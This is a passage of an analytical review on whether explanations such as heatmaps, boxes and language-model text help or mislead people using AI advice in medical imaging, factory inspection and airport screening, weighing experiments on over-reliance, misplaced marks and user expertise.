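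A rate of 72% would still be high, especially as the specialists knew that some of the predictions were wrong. But "wrong" meant that the prediction differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic. Two specialists thought aloud, and their comments suggest that the misclassified cases were much harder and probably borderline, so a specialist who agreed with sending such a patient home may have been reasonable. The specialists also saw the correct predictions first, which may have encouraged them to trust the later ones. And since no group saw the AI's predictions without explanations, it is unknown how often the specialists would have agreed without them.

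Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people about chest X-rays. They call the participants physicians, although 15% were medical students. Participants saw eight kinds of explanation, including heatmaps, boxes, written reports and chatbot conversations, as well as a diagnosis with no explanation. For each kind, they judged one right and one wrong AI diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses.

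Survey participants gave their highest ratings to a box combined with a written report, and found it the easiest format to understand. Yet 32% of their diagnoses with it were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. Heatmaps led to the most wrong diagnoses. But each format had only one wrong case, so differences between formats could reflect how hard that case was. The survey supports the narrower point that people can like an explanation and still make many mistakes with it.

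Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy compared with no explanation, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. This is closer to what critics fear, because the harm came without the usual compensating gain. But a misleading explanation also contains false information, and a student who believes it may be reasoning well from false premises. To isolate persuasion, an experiment would have to give everyone the same wrong diagnosis and add an explanation for only some of them, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

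### The reply that AI errors are rarer in practice

Supporters of explanations can reply that these studies contain far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. A quarter of the ChestAId diagnoses were wrong, half of Jabbour and colleagues' AI vignettes used biased models, and half of the predictions in the Italian and German surveys were wrong. If an AI is right on 95% of X-rays, the mistakes people make by following it should matter much less than the correct diagnoses it helps them make.

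If AI advice were right on 950 of 1,000 films, the ChestAId results imply that boxes would produce about 71 more correct diagnoses than prototypes on those films and about one fewer on the other 50. In Jabbour and colleagues' survey, clinicians averaged about four points below their baseline over the six AI vignettes without heatmaps, and about two points below it with them. If only one vignette in 20 had used a biased model, they would have averaged about 2.2 points above baseline without heatmaps and 3.7 above it with them.

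This answers the claim that explanations do more harm than good overall, but not the claim that people fail to catch the AI's errors. A study can test the second claim only if it includes enough errors. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* used only correct AI outputs, and acknowledges that its results therefore provide no evidence about automation bias.

The calculation also assumes that people would treat each error the same way if errors were rare. They might do worse, because someone who has seen 50 correct diagnoses in a row has less reason to check the next one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions about mammograms before any wrong ones. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong, and on those even very experienced readers rated only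 45.5% of mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when the suggestions were right. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Doctors in a real clinic might also be more careful, since they have a patient in front of them and can order another test. None of the experiments in this section varied how often the AI was wrong, so they don't show which effect is larger.

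The AI's errors are also more common among marked cases than among cases overall. In the X-ray experiment by Senoner and colleagues, the AI was right on 90% of films, but three of the eight it flagged as probable lesions were healthy, an error rate of more than a third. At that rate, boxes would still beat prototypes on the ChestAId averages, but the margin would almost disappear if the true loss under wrong advice were at the worse end of its range.

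Biased models are a further problem because their errors fall mostly on particular patients. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them from people over 80, and gets 40 of those 100 wrong but only ten of the other 900. It is 95% accurate overall but wrong for 40% of the oldest patients. According to Jabbour and colleagues' figures, clinicians do better with the AI and its heatmaps than with no AI only if fewer than about a third of cases involve biased predictions. A hospital could therefore see a benefit on average while its oldest patients got worse diagnoses than they would have without the AI.

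## The case that explanations add little to the prediction itself

A more sceptical view is that evidence hardly changes what users do, whereas the persuasion view holds that it changes their decisions for better when the AI is right and for worse when it is wrong. A doctor who learns that an AI rates a scan as probably cancerous already has most of what the AI can offer, and highlighting parts of the scan in colour adds little. If so, Δc and Δw in the accuracy formula would both be close to zero, and evidence would barely affect accuracy, whatever the mix of right and wrong advice.

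### The "false hope" argument

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection against bias that people expect of them, at least for decisions about a single patient. They would rather developers validated models rigorously, on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere. They also caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

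Some heatmaps misrepresent how a model reached its decision, and even faithful ones give incomplete explanations. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, point out that a heatmap can show which part of an image a model used but not what the model detected there. Radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, quoted in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, says such maps aren't yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* opposes a legal requirement for explanations because most current models would need them added after the fact, using methods of this kind.

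Some also argue that medicine already accepts treatments and tools that work without anyone knowing why. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding its mechanism. Abgrall and colleagues also give the example of the Hypotension Prediction Index, software that uses the shape of the pulse wave to warn of a fall in blood pressure during surgery, with no simple physiological explanation. Intensive-care doctors can't always say why one patient got a bed and another didn't, so demanding reasons only from AI may be a double standard. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reviewed 44 publications, of which 27 argued that explanations weren't ethically required, in some cases depending on the context, and 17 argued that they were.

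### Replies from ethics and from model testing

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023) discusses a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. It had learned that asthma lowered the risk. In the training data, patients with asthma did die less often, but only because doctors had sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

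This example is a problem for the advice to validate models instead of explaining them. If a second hospital also treated patients with asthma aggressively, those patients would have died less often there too, and the model would have passed a test on that hospital's records. The harm would start only when doctors acted on the predictions. Anyone who could see that asthma lowered the model's predicted risk would have spotted the mistake at once.

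Abgrall and colleagues describe similar discoveries. One model predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. Some models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on features such as the letter marking the right side of the film. But researchers made these discoveries while examining the models, not while deciding about a patient. Ghassemi and colleagues' argument is about doctors treating patients. In Jabbour and colleagues' survey, hospital clinicians mostly failed to notice that a model was biased, even when its heatmap highlighted the wrong features.

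Adams defends explanation on ethical grounds as well. He supports a principle of "explicability", which covers how a system works and who is responsible for it, alongside the four traditional principles of medical ethics. *"Just" Accuracy?* (2022) argues that fair procedure requires explanations when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. A patient refused an intensive-care bed, for example, may want to know why and to contest the decision. This argument holds even if explanations never make a decision more accurate. But the explanations must be faithful, because a patient can't contest a decision using reasons that had nothing to do with it.

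### Thirty-five neurosurgeons and 25 brain scans

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, measured the effects of the AI's prediction and its heatmap separately. They asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents, to read 25 MRI scans of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. The neurosurgeons had to tell glioblastoma, the most aggressive form, from lower grades. They judged each scan first on their own, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a heatmap. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans. The researchers had compared 16 heatmap methods and chosen the most faithful one, so a poor choice of method is less likely to explain a poor result.

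| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 56.2% | 47.2% | 48.3% |

(The last two rows follow from the published counts of decisions. They don't combine exactly into the first row, which gives equal weight to six neurosurgeons who stopped early.)

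The prediction made a statistically significant difference and the heatmap didn't. Seeing the prediction led the neurosurgeons to change 44 of 759 decisions, 36 of them for the better. Seeing the heatmap led them to change only 13, nine for the better and four for the worse. That small number of changes is more informative than the share that were wrong, 31%, which Ud Din and colleagues' review stresses. With only 13 changes, one different decision would have moved that share by eight points. If every decision is treated as independent, the heatmap's effect on accuracy was between a loss of 0.3 points and a gain of 1.6.

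That range applies only to heatmaps shown last. By then each neurosurgeon had answered the same question twice, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate reluctance to change an answer from the effect of the heatmap. In Senoner and colleagues' experiments, where heatmaps helped, people saw the score and the heatmap together before making their only decision.

The neurosurgeons' comments suggest that the heatmap was also a problem. One wondered whether the colour marked dead tissue inside the tumour, then noticed a larger area of dead tissue with no colour. Others asked why areas outside the tumour were coloured. Before each heatmap appeared, the neurosurgeons were asked whether they wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of scans. They were more likely to want it when they disagreed with the AI, which is when an explanation should be most useful.

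### Photographs of faces

In Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, 31 medical geneticists looked at 18 photographs of faces and labelled each as one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected". They answered once unaided and once with AI. Eighteen, assigned at random, saw only the AI's probabilities. The other 13 also saw a heatmap and a chart of how much the eyes, nose and mouth contributed to its prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong on about a third.

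| Change from the unaided answer | Probabilities only | Probabilities with heatmap and chart |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| AI wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| All photographs | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |

The explanations made no significant difference, and wrong advice lowered accuracy by almost the same amount with and without them. On a scale from −2 to +2, geneticists who saw the explanations rated the probabilities at 0.54 and the heatmaps at −0.44. But with 31 people, the spread of their results is consistent with anything from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about six. An effect as large as the 4.7 points that Senoner and colleagues found among radiologists could have gone undetected.

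Ud Din and colleagues list further null results. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate when coloured maps accompanied the AI's predictions. In a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps didn't reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added figures about the marked features. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, by contrast, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw heatmaps, but they had already read every scan once without them.

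### An emergency department during the pandemic

One hospital deployment can't show that heatmaps leave diagnoses unchanged, though reviewers also cite it as evidence for this. In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) gave emergency physicians in two Californian hospitals a tool that coloured chest X-rays by the probability of pneumonia at each point. They then asked 45 physicians three short questions about it and received 202 responses. They didn't record what the physicians would have diagnosed without the tool. They also had no AI without a heatmap to compare it with, because the heatmap was itself the prediction.

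In 41 responses, or 20%, the physician said the tool had contributed to a decision. Twelve of these mentioned the treatment plan, 11 mentioned diagnostic tests and six mentioned the final diagnosis. Several physicians said the tool had prompted them to order a COVID-19 test that came back positive. So the tool apparently made no difference most of the time, but occasionally it made an important difference. Many X-rays leave little room for doubt, so a good tool could produce the same results as a useless one. Carlile and colleagues present the survey only as a source of hypotheses.

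### Pooled results from 106 experiments

The broadest evidence covers both medicine and other fields. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, all published between 2020 and mid-2023. Explanations made no significant difference to how well the combinations did. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. These losses were in decision-making tasks, and they tended to occur when the AI was more accurate than the people.

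This supports the view that explanations add little on average. It is weaker evidence about any particular kind of inspection or diagnosis, because the pooled studies cover very different tasks, and explanations could help in some and harm in others even when the average effect is near zero. Ud Din and colleagues later reviewed studies of medical imaging but judged them too varied to pool, so their review doesn't settle the question.

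### When checking costs less than starting afresh

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that the results are so often null because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. If checking the answer takes as much effort as working it out afresh, the user will either do the whole task or take the answer on trust, and the explanation changes nothing. They think most decisions don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

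In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The AI named the exit, and an explanation could show the route. Solving a hard maze takes a long time, but checking whether a drawn route crosses a wall takes seconds. People followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made checking much easier than solving. They also relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them more money, which suggests that they were weighing the effort against the reward.

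For marks on images, it helps to divide the work into searching for the suspicious place and judging what is there. A mark can shorten the search, but it leaves the judgment as hard as before. With invented times, the saving from a perfectly placed mark would be:

| Task | Search | Judgment | Share of the work saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing component on a circuit board | 4 s | 0.5 s | 89% |
| Faint lesion on a chest X-ray | 6 s | 10 s | 38% |
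| Grade of a plainly visible brain tumour | 1 s | 20 s | 5% |

Heatmaps help most with a missing component, because the inspector can see whether the marked socket is empty. This fits the results from the Siemens factory, where heatmaps improved responses to both right and wrong advice. It also fits the results for neurosurgeons and geneticists. A glioma is usually easy to find on an MRI and a face has few places to search, so nearly all the difficulty was in judging what they saw, and the heatmaps didn't help with that.

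A faint lung lesion falls in between, because a radiologist can find the shadow and still not know what it is. The account therefore predicts that heatmaps will help somewhat in finding lesions but little in rejecting false alarms. In Senoner and colleagues' study, radiologists with heatmaps overruled no more wrong advice, as predicted, but they found no more lesions either. Their gain was on healthy films, which had no lesion to highlight. They may have seen that the colour covered nothing suspicious, or the heatmap may merely have reassured them.

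The account was also partly built to explain null results like these, so fitting them is a weak test. A stronger test would use one factory and one AI, and compare missing components with ambiguous solder joints, both with and without marks. If the account is right, marks should help workers overrule false alarms about the components but not about the joints.

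## What happens when the highlight is in the wrong place

An AI can classify a product correctly but mark the wrong part of it. For example, it might classify a circuit board as defective but colour a sound component instead of the empty socket. The three views predict different effects from this error. If people use marks to check the AI, they should see that the component is sound and search the rest of the board. If marks mainly persuade, people should accept the verdict, which is correct here. If marks add little, a misplaced one should do little harm.

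### Two experiments with chocolate bars

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) varied the two kinds of error separately in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*. They ran two experiments in Dresden, each with 30 people from a university participant pool. Most were in their twenties, and none took part as a professional inspector.

Participants judged photographs of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars. Before each photograph, they saw the AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay", and then had five seconds to decide whether any bar had a fault. In one half of the experiment, they had only the verdict. In the other half, a red box also appeared on the photograph whenever the verdict was "faulty". Half of the participants started with the boxes.

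The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. Two thirds of the moulds contained a fault. Of every 150 moulds in the second experiment, the AI correctly flagged 85 as faulty, but the box surrounded an intact bar on 15 of those. It also passed 15 faulty moulds and wrongly flagged 15 sound ones. The first experiment used the same proportions with 90 moulds and included six kinds of fault. Some were easy to spot, so the second experiment used only small fractures, the hardest kind to spot. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the verdicts or boxes were.

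The table shows how often participants gave the wrong answer.

| Mould, verdict and box | First experiment, plain AI | First experiment, boxes | Second experiment, plain AI | Second experiment, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, correctly flagged, box on the fault | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Faulty, correctly flagged, box elsewhere | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Faulty, wrongly passed, no box | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
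| Sound, correctly passed, no box | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Sound, wrongly flagged, box on an intact bar | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. In the second experiment, correct boxes nearly eliminated errors and cut the average decision time from 3.2 to 1.2 seconds. Misplaced boxes didn't significantly change the time, but people who saw them missed more than half of the faults.

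None of the three views predicted this. The AI's verdict was correct every time the box was misplaced, but participants seem to have checked the box, found nothing wrong there and concluded that the whole mould was sound. They rejected correct advice because the explanation for it was bad, which is under-reliance.

The averages don't show this harm. Across all 150 moulds in the second experiment, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. Accuracy rose from about 76% to 91% when the AI's verdict was right and barely changed when it was wrong. A factory that measured only these averages would conclude that the boxes worked well and wouldn't notice the misplaced ones.

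The same figures give a rough limit on how many boxes can be misplaced. On correctly flagged faulty moulds in the second experiment, a correct box removed 30.8 points of error and a misplaced one added 24.8. If a share m of the boxes is misplaced, the boxes reduce errors as long as

30.8(1 − m) > 24.8m

which means that m must be below about 55%. The first experiment gives 58%. Some real heatmaps are near this limit. The hottest points of Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray heatmaps missed the radiologists' outlines 42.5% or 61.9% of the time, depending on the network. Chest X-rays are very different from chocolate, though, and a hot point just outside an outline may still lead a radiologist to the right place.

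### Where the participants looked

Müller and colleagues also tracked participants' eye movements. With a misplaced box, participants in the second experiment spent 1.6 seconds looking at the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had no box. They looked at the actual fault on 53.6% of these moulds, compared with 74.9% without the box. So they missed many of the faults because they never looked at them. Most participants searched the rest of the mould to some extent, but the time they spent varied widely.

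Cutting the search short worked well when the AI had wrongly flagged a sound mould. Participants looked at the box, saw an intact bar and correctly passed the mould about a second sooner than with plain AI. But when a box surrounds an intact bar, the user can't tell whether the verdict is wrong or only the box is misplaced. The two errors were equally common in these experiments, so half of the moulds with a box on an intact bar had a fault elsewhere. On a production line with nine false alarms for every misplaced box, only one such mould in ten would have a fault, and passing them quickly would be easier to defend.

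When the AI's verdict came with boxes, participants did about as badly with a misplaced box as when the AI missed the fault and showed no box. Müller and colleagues point out that misplaced boxes seem so harmful partly because participants who saw the verdict without boxes did better when it was "faulty" than when it was "okay". A correct "faulty" verdict encouraged them to keep looking, and a misplaced box cancelled that benefit.

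### How marks draw attention away from the rest of an image

Psychologists had studied this problem for decades, in research on visual cueing, before anyone called such marks explanations. A cue is a signal, such as an arrow or a circle, that points to a possible target. People find targets faster and more often at the cued place, but they tend to miss targets elsewhere. Müller and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment with radiological images in which complete circles helped people find tumours inside them better than broken circles did, but were worse for tumours outside. They conclude from this literature that the most effective cues also carry the highest risk.

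Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested whether people search less after a wrong cue. They analysed results from 163 people, nearly all recruited online, who looked for a letter T among Ls on a background made to resemble breast tissue. One group saw no cues. The other two saw a red circle around one letter on many of the displays. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other.

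| | No circles | Circle usually right | Circle usually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| T found when the circle surrounded it | – | 89% | 84% |
| T found when the circle surrounded an L | – | 42% | 62% |
| T found overall | 63% | 78% | 67% |

Wrong circles harmed only the group whose circles were usually right. When there was no T but a circle surrounded an L, this group gave up after 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 seconds for the group whose circles were usually wrong. Moher and colleagues call this early quitting. It was partly a reasonable strategy because, given the experiment's design, displays with a circled L also contained a T only 20% of the time for the group with usually correct circles, compared with 43% for the other group.

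The 55% limit for chocolate boxes is therefore only a rough guide, because people adjust how carefully they search to how reliable the marks are. If most boxes were misplaced, users would probably learn to keep searching, and each misplaced box would do less harm. A factory or hospital that buys a good system has more reason to worry, because its marks will rarely be wrong and users will search least carefully when one is.

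### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography is an older medical example. The software marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays so that readers will look at them. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* explains that readers miss some cancers because they never look at the right place, and others because they see the abnormality but dismiss it. The marks were meant to prevent the first kind of miss.

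In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British film readers mammograms with marks from a commercial CAD system. The mammograms came from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many cancers that the software had missed. Another 19 readers later judged the same mammograms without the marks. The table shows how often readers correctly recalled the women with cancer for further tests.

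| Software's output | Number of cancers | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| No marks at all | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding these six, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the cancers CAD had not marked, compared with 54% for readers without it.

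Alberdi and colleagues planned the second study only after seeing the surprising results of the first, so they couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. The groups may have differed from the start. Readers with CAD also did nine points worse on correctly marked cancers, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. If those nine points reflect a general difference between the groups, misplaced marks account for only about four points of harm and missing marks for about 16, so the study is much better evidence about missing marks than about misplaced ones.

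It also differs from the chocolate experiments in that CAD gave no verdict on the woman as a whole. The closest it came to an "okay" was a mammogram without marks, and the readers had learned in an earlier trial that the software usually marked cancers. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the readers either stopped searching too soon or noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. In the second case, eye tracking would show the reader looking straight at the cancer. Patterson and Kunar (2024) report in *The message matters* that later research has also found that people make more errors when CAD fails.

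CAD can also help readers find difficult cancers, but it can increase false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, radiologists detected 30.7% of a group of barely visible cancers with CAD and 22.3% without it. They also recalled 23.9% of healthy women with CAD and 16.9% without it. The two increases are almost the same size, so the radiologists may simply have become more willing to recall women.

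### Knives in bags with an explosives alarm

Airport screeners face a version of this problem when a bag contains a threat that the software isn't designed to detect. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners with realistic X-ray images of cabin bags and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had to find bombs, guns and knives. A simulated explosives detector put a red frame around anything that might be a bomb. In some bags, the frame surrounded a harmless object while a gun or knife lay elsewhere.

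The screeners missed more knives when the detector marked something else in the bag, even though they were experienced and the researchers had told them beforehand that a bag with a false alarm could contain a gun or knife elsewhere. A general warning therefore doesn't seem to be enough. Huegli and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which students missed most of the knives when the mark was on something else.

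### Cases where marks did not narrow the search

People sometimes look at more of an image when it is marked. In the pilot study *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes and again at least two weeks later without them. When a box was correctly placed, they found the lesion sooner than without it, but then looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer. The readings with boxes always came first, though, so practice may have made the second readings quicker.

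The radiologists also differed on the 12 films where the software left a lesion unmarked. One radiologist found eight of these lesions without boxes and two with them, while the other two radiologists did slightly better with boxes. Three people are too few to show which response is typical. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast their results with a larger mammography study, in which readers using AI looked at less of the breast but diagnosed more accurately.

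Written explanations can also shift attention. In Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, the median share of viewing time that 16 hospital staff spent on AI advice rose from 18.8% without explanations to 23.7% with them, while the share they spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. They accepted about as much advice either way, and some of the change in viewing time must reflect the extra text to read.

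### When marks are slightly off

Müller and colleagues never placed a wrong box next to the fault, so their results don't show how a near miss affects human accuracy. But their boxes suggest that making a box wider than the fault could make near misses less harmful. Each box was 80 pixels wide and each fault about 20, so a box could be off by 30 pixels to either side, almost the width of a chocolate bar, and still contain the whole fault.

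Engineers can measure how far their system's marks fall from known defects and make the marks large enough to cover most of that error. Users then search a slightly larger area, but they are less likely to see a tight outline around a sound component and reject a correct verdict. On the hypothetical inspection line described earlier, each patch of the anomaly map covers about eight millimetres of the board, so an outline around a single small component would suggest more precision than the map has.

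If marks are often far from the defect, a larger box won't help. A factory could then show the verdict without a mark, or tell inspectors to search the whole product when they find nothing at the marked place. To choose between these, it needs to know how often the mark and the verdict are each right. Huegli and colleagues recommend that airports consider sending every bag with an alarm for a further check, so that the screener doesn't have to judge the alarm from the image.

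### Defects that the system has never seen

A detector trained on known defects may leave a new kind of defect unmarked, or mark something harmless elsewhere on the same product. The inspector may then miss the real defect, as a screener may miss a knife when the alarm is for explosives. Anomaly maps are less prone to this problem, but they can still miss a defect that differs little from faultless examples.

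One precaution is to have people search before they see any marks. In Kunar's experiments with mammograms (*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, 2022), participants missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first than when the marks appeared straight away, and they raised no more false alarms. Letting people choose whether to see the marks worked less well because few chose to see them. Searching first loses much of the time that marks save, so a factory might reserve it for new products or for a random sample of each shift's output.

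Factories could also borrow a method from airports, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real passengers' bags. A factory could edit some of its photographs to include defects that its system wasn't trained to find, with marks elsewhere or no marks, and count how many of these defects its inspectors still catch.

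## Whether specialists, other doctors or lay people benefit

If marked evidence works by letting people check the AI, it should help those who know enough to check and may mislead those who don't. But specialists also make fewer mistakes on their own, so any kind of help has less room to improve their accuracy. It is therefore unclear in advance whether a dermatologist, a family doctor or a lay person with a phone camera would gain most from the same explanation.

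### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested lay people and doctors with the same four kinds of AI output in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, presents it as a warning about patients who arrive at the clinic convinced of a wrong diagnosis.

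The 623 lay participants first learned the usual warning signs of melanoma, such as an asymmetrical shape, an irregular border and several colours. They then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, and half were of people with dark skin. The AI was right on ten of the 12.

Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. One group, chosen at random, saw nothing else. The other groups also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short text by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The researchers' own classifier made the diagnosis, and they instructed GPT-4V to justify it even when it was wrong. The text therefore didn't necessarily reflect how the classifier reached its diagnosis.

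About half of the participants answered alone before they saw the AI. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they saw it.

| Output | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The outputs that helped most when the AI was right also did most harm when it was wrong, as the persuasion view predicts. Compared with plain AI, the text added 4.8 points on right advice and took away 6.5 on wrong advice. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the change in accuracy is

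ΔA = 4.8p − 6.5(1 − p)

This equals zero when p is about 0.58. The text therefore did much better than plain AI in the experiment, where p was 0.83, although it made people worse at catching errors.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the table's neat order suggests. The text's advantage on right advice and its disadvantage on wrong advice could each be due to chance. But the gap between the right-advice and wrong-advice columns was significantly larger with the text (34.5 points) than with plain AI (23.2 points; P = 0.03). This is reasonable evidence that the text made lay people follow the AI more, but there is no such evidence for heatmaps or similar images.

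Participants don't seem to have judged the text by its quality. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and when the AI was right, even text they rated poor raised accuracy by about nine points more than poor similar images and 11 points more than poor heatmaps. In one case, the AI called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and the text read, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The tutorial had taught participants to look for asymmetry, and they could see it in the mole, but they had no experience of how much asymmetry a harmless mole can have.

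Nearly all of the overall gain came from harmless moles, on which accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by only 0.5 points, which isn't significant. An app that worked this way might save people some unnecessary worry and appointments, but these results give no reason to expect it to find more cancers.

### Primary care physicians naming skin diseases

Xu and colleagues gave a much harder task to 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. The physicians looked at a photograph, without any medical history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses in order. Most photographs showed one of four diseases, including Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis, and the rest showed 30 other conditions.

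The AI was right about 79% of the time, but only because the researchers had selected photographs to produce that figure. In ordinary testing, its accuracy averaged 48% across the four main diseases.

On their own, the physicians put the correct disease first in 11.5% of cases. The AI raised this by 21.5 points, to about 33%. The physicians included the correct disease anywhere among their three diagnoses in 16.1% of cases on their own and in about 60% with the AI. The last two columns of the table compare each explanation with plain AI, in percentage points.

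| Output | Gain, first diagnosis | Gain, any of three | First diagnosis against plain AI, AI right | First diagnosis against plain AI, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI | +25.8 | +45.0 | – | – |
| Heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 | −3.5 | +4.4 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 | −4.8 | +3.9 |
| Language-model text | +17.7 | +36.9 | −10.0 | +2.8 |

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with only the model's prediction. That is true of their first diagnosis, but they did slightly better with heatmaps when all three diagnoses are counted. None of the differences between outputs is statistically significant. The gains could be measured only for physicians who had first answered alone, roughly 19 for each output. Compared with showing only the prediction, the text's effect on first diagnoses could be anything from a loss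 of about 21 points to a gain of four.

### Whether the physicians resisted wrong advice

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about two points at most, whichever output they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them from the AI's errors. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians use the explanation to check a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form one.

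That may be true, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen by 21 points, as it did for the lay people who read the text.

When there are many possible answers, accuracy also doesn't show whether a physician followed wrong advice. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, the physician first writes "atopic dermatitis", and the AI suggests "pityriasis rosea". If the physician switches to the AI's answer, this is over-reliance, but accuracy stays the same because both answers are wrong. With only two possible answers, as in the mole task, a person who is wrong after wrong advice must have agreed with it. To measure over-reliance among the physicians, the researchers would have to count how often the physicians' final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one.

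The three answer boxes may also have protected the physicians from wrong AI advice. The AI improved their full lists by twice as much as their first diagnoses, so many of them probably kept their own favourite and wrote the AI's suggestion underneath. That would also have reduced the benefit of right advice. A physician who always put the AI's diagnosis first would have been right about 79% of the time, instead of 33%. In this experiment, under-reliance lowered the physicians' accuracy far more than over-reliance could have.

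To compare skill more fairly, Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than physicians, and 7.3 points higher among people who knew less about skin disease. Both differences were significant.

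People can also be labelled deferential because they don't know the answer. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would still misdiagnose both cases in which the AI's advice was wrong 78% of the time, and so count as deferential. For a lay person with a 70% chance of being right on each mole, the figure would be 9%. Students who know less than physicians would therefore be labelled deferential more often, even if they paid the AI no more attention.

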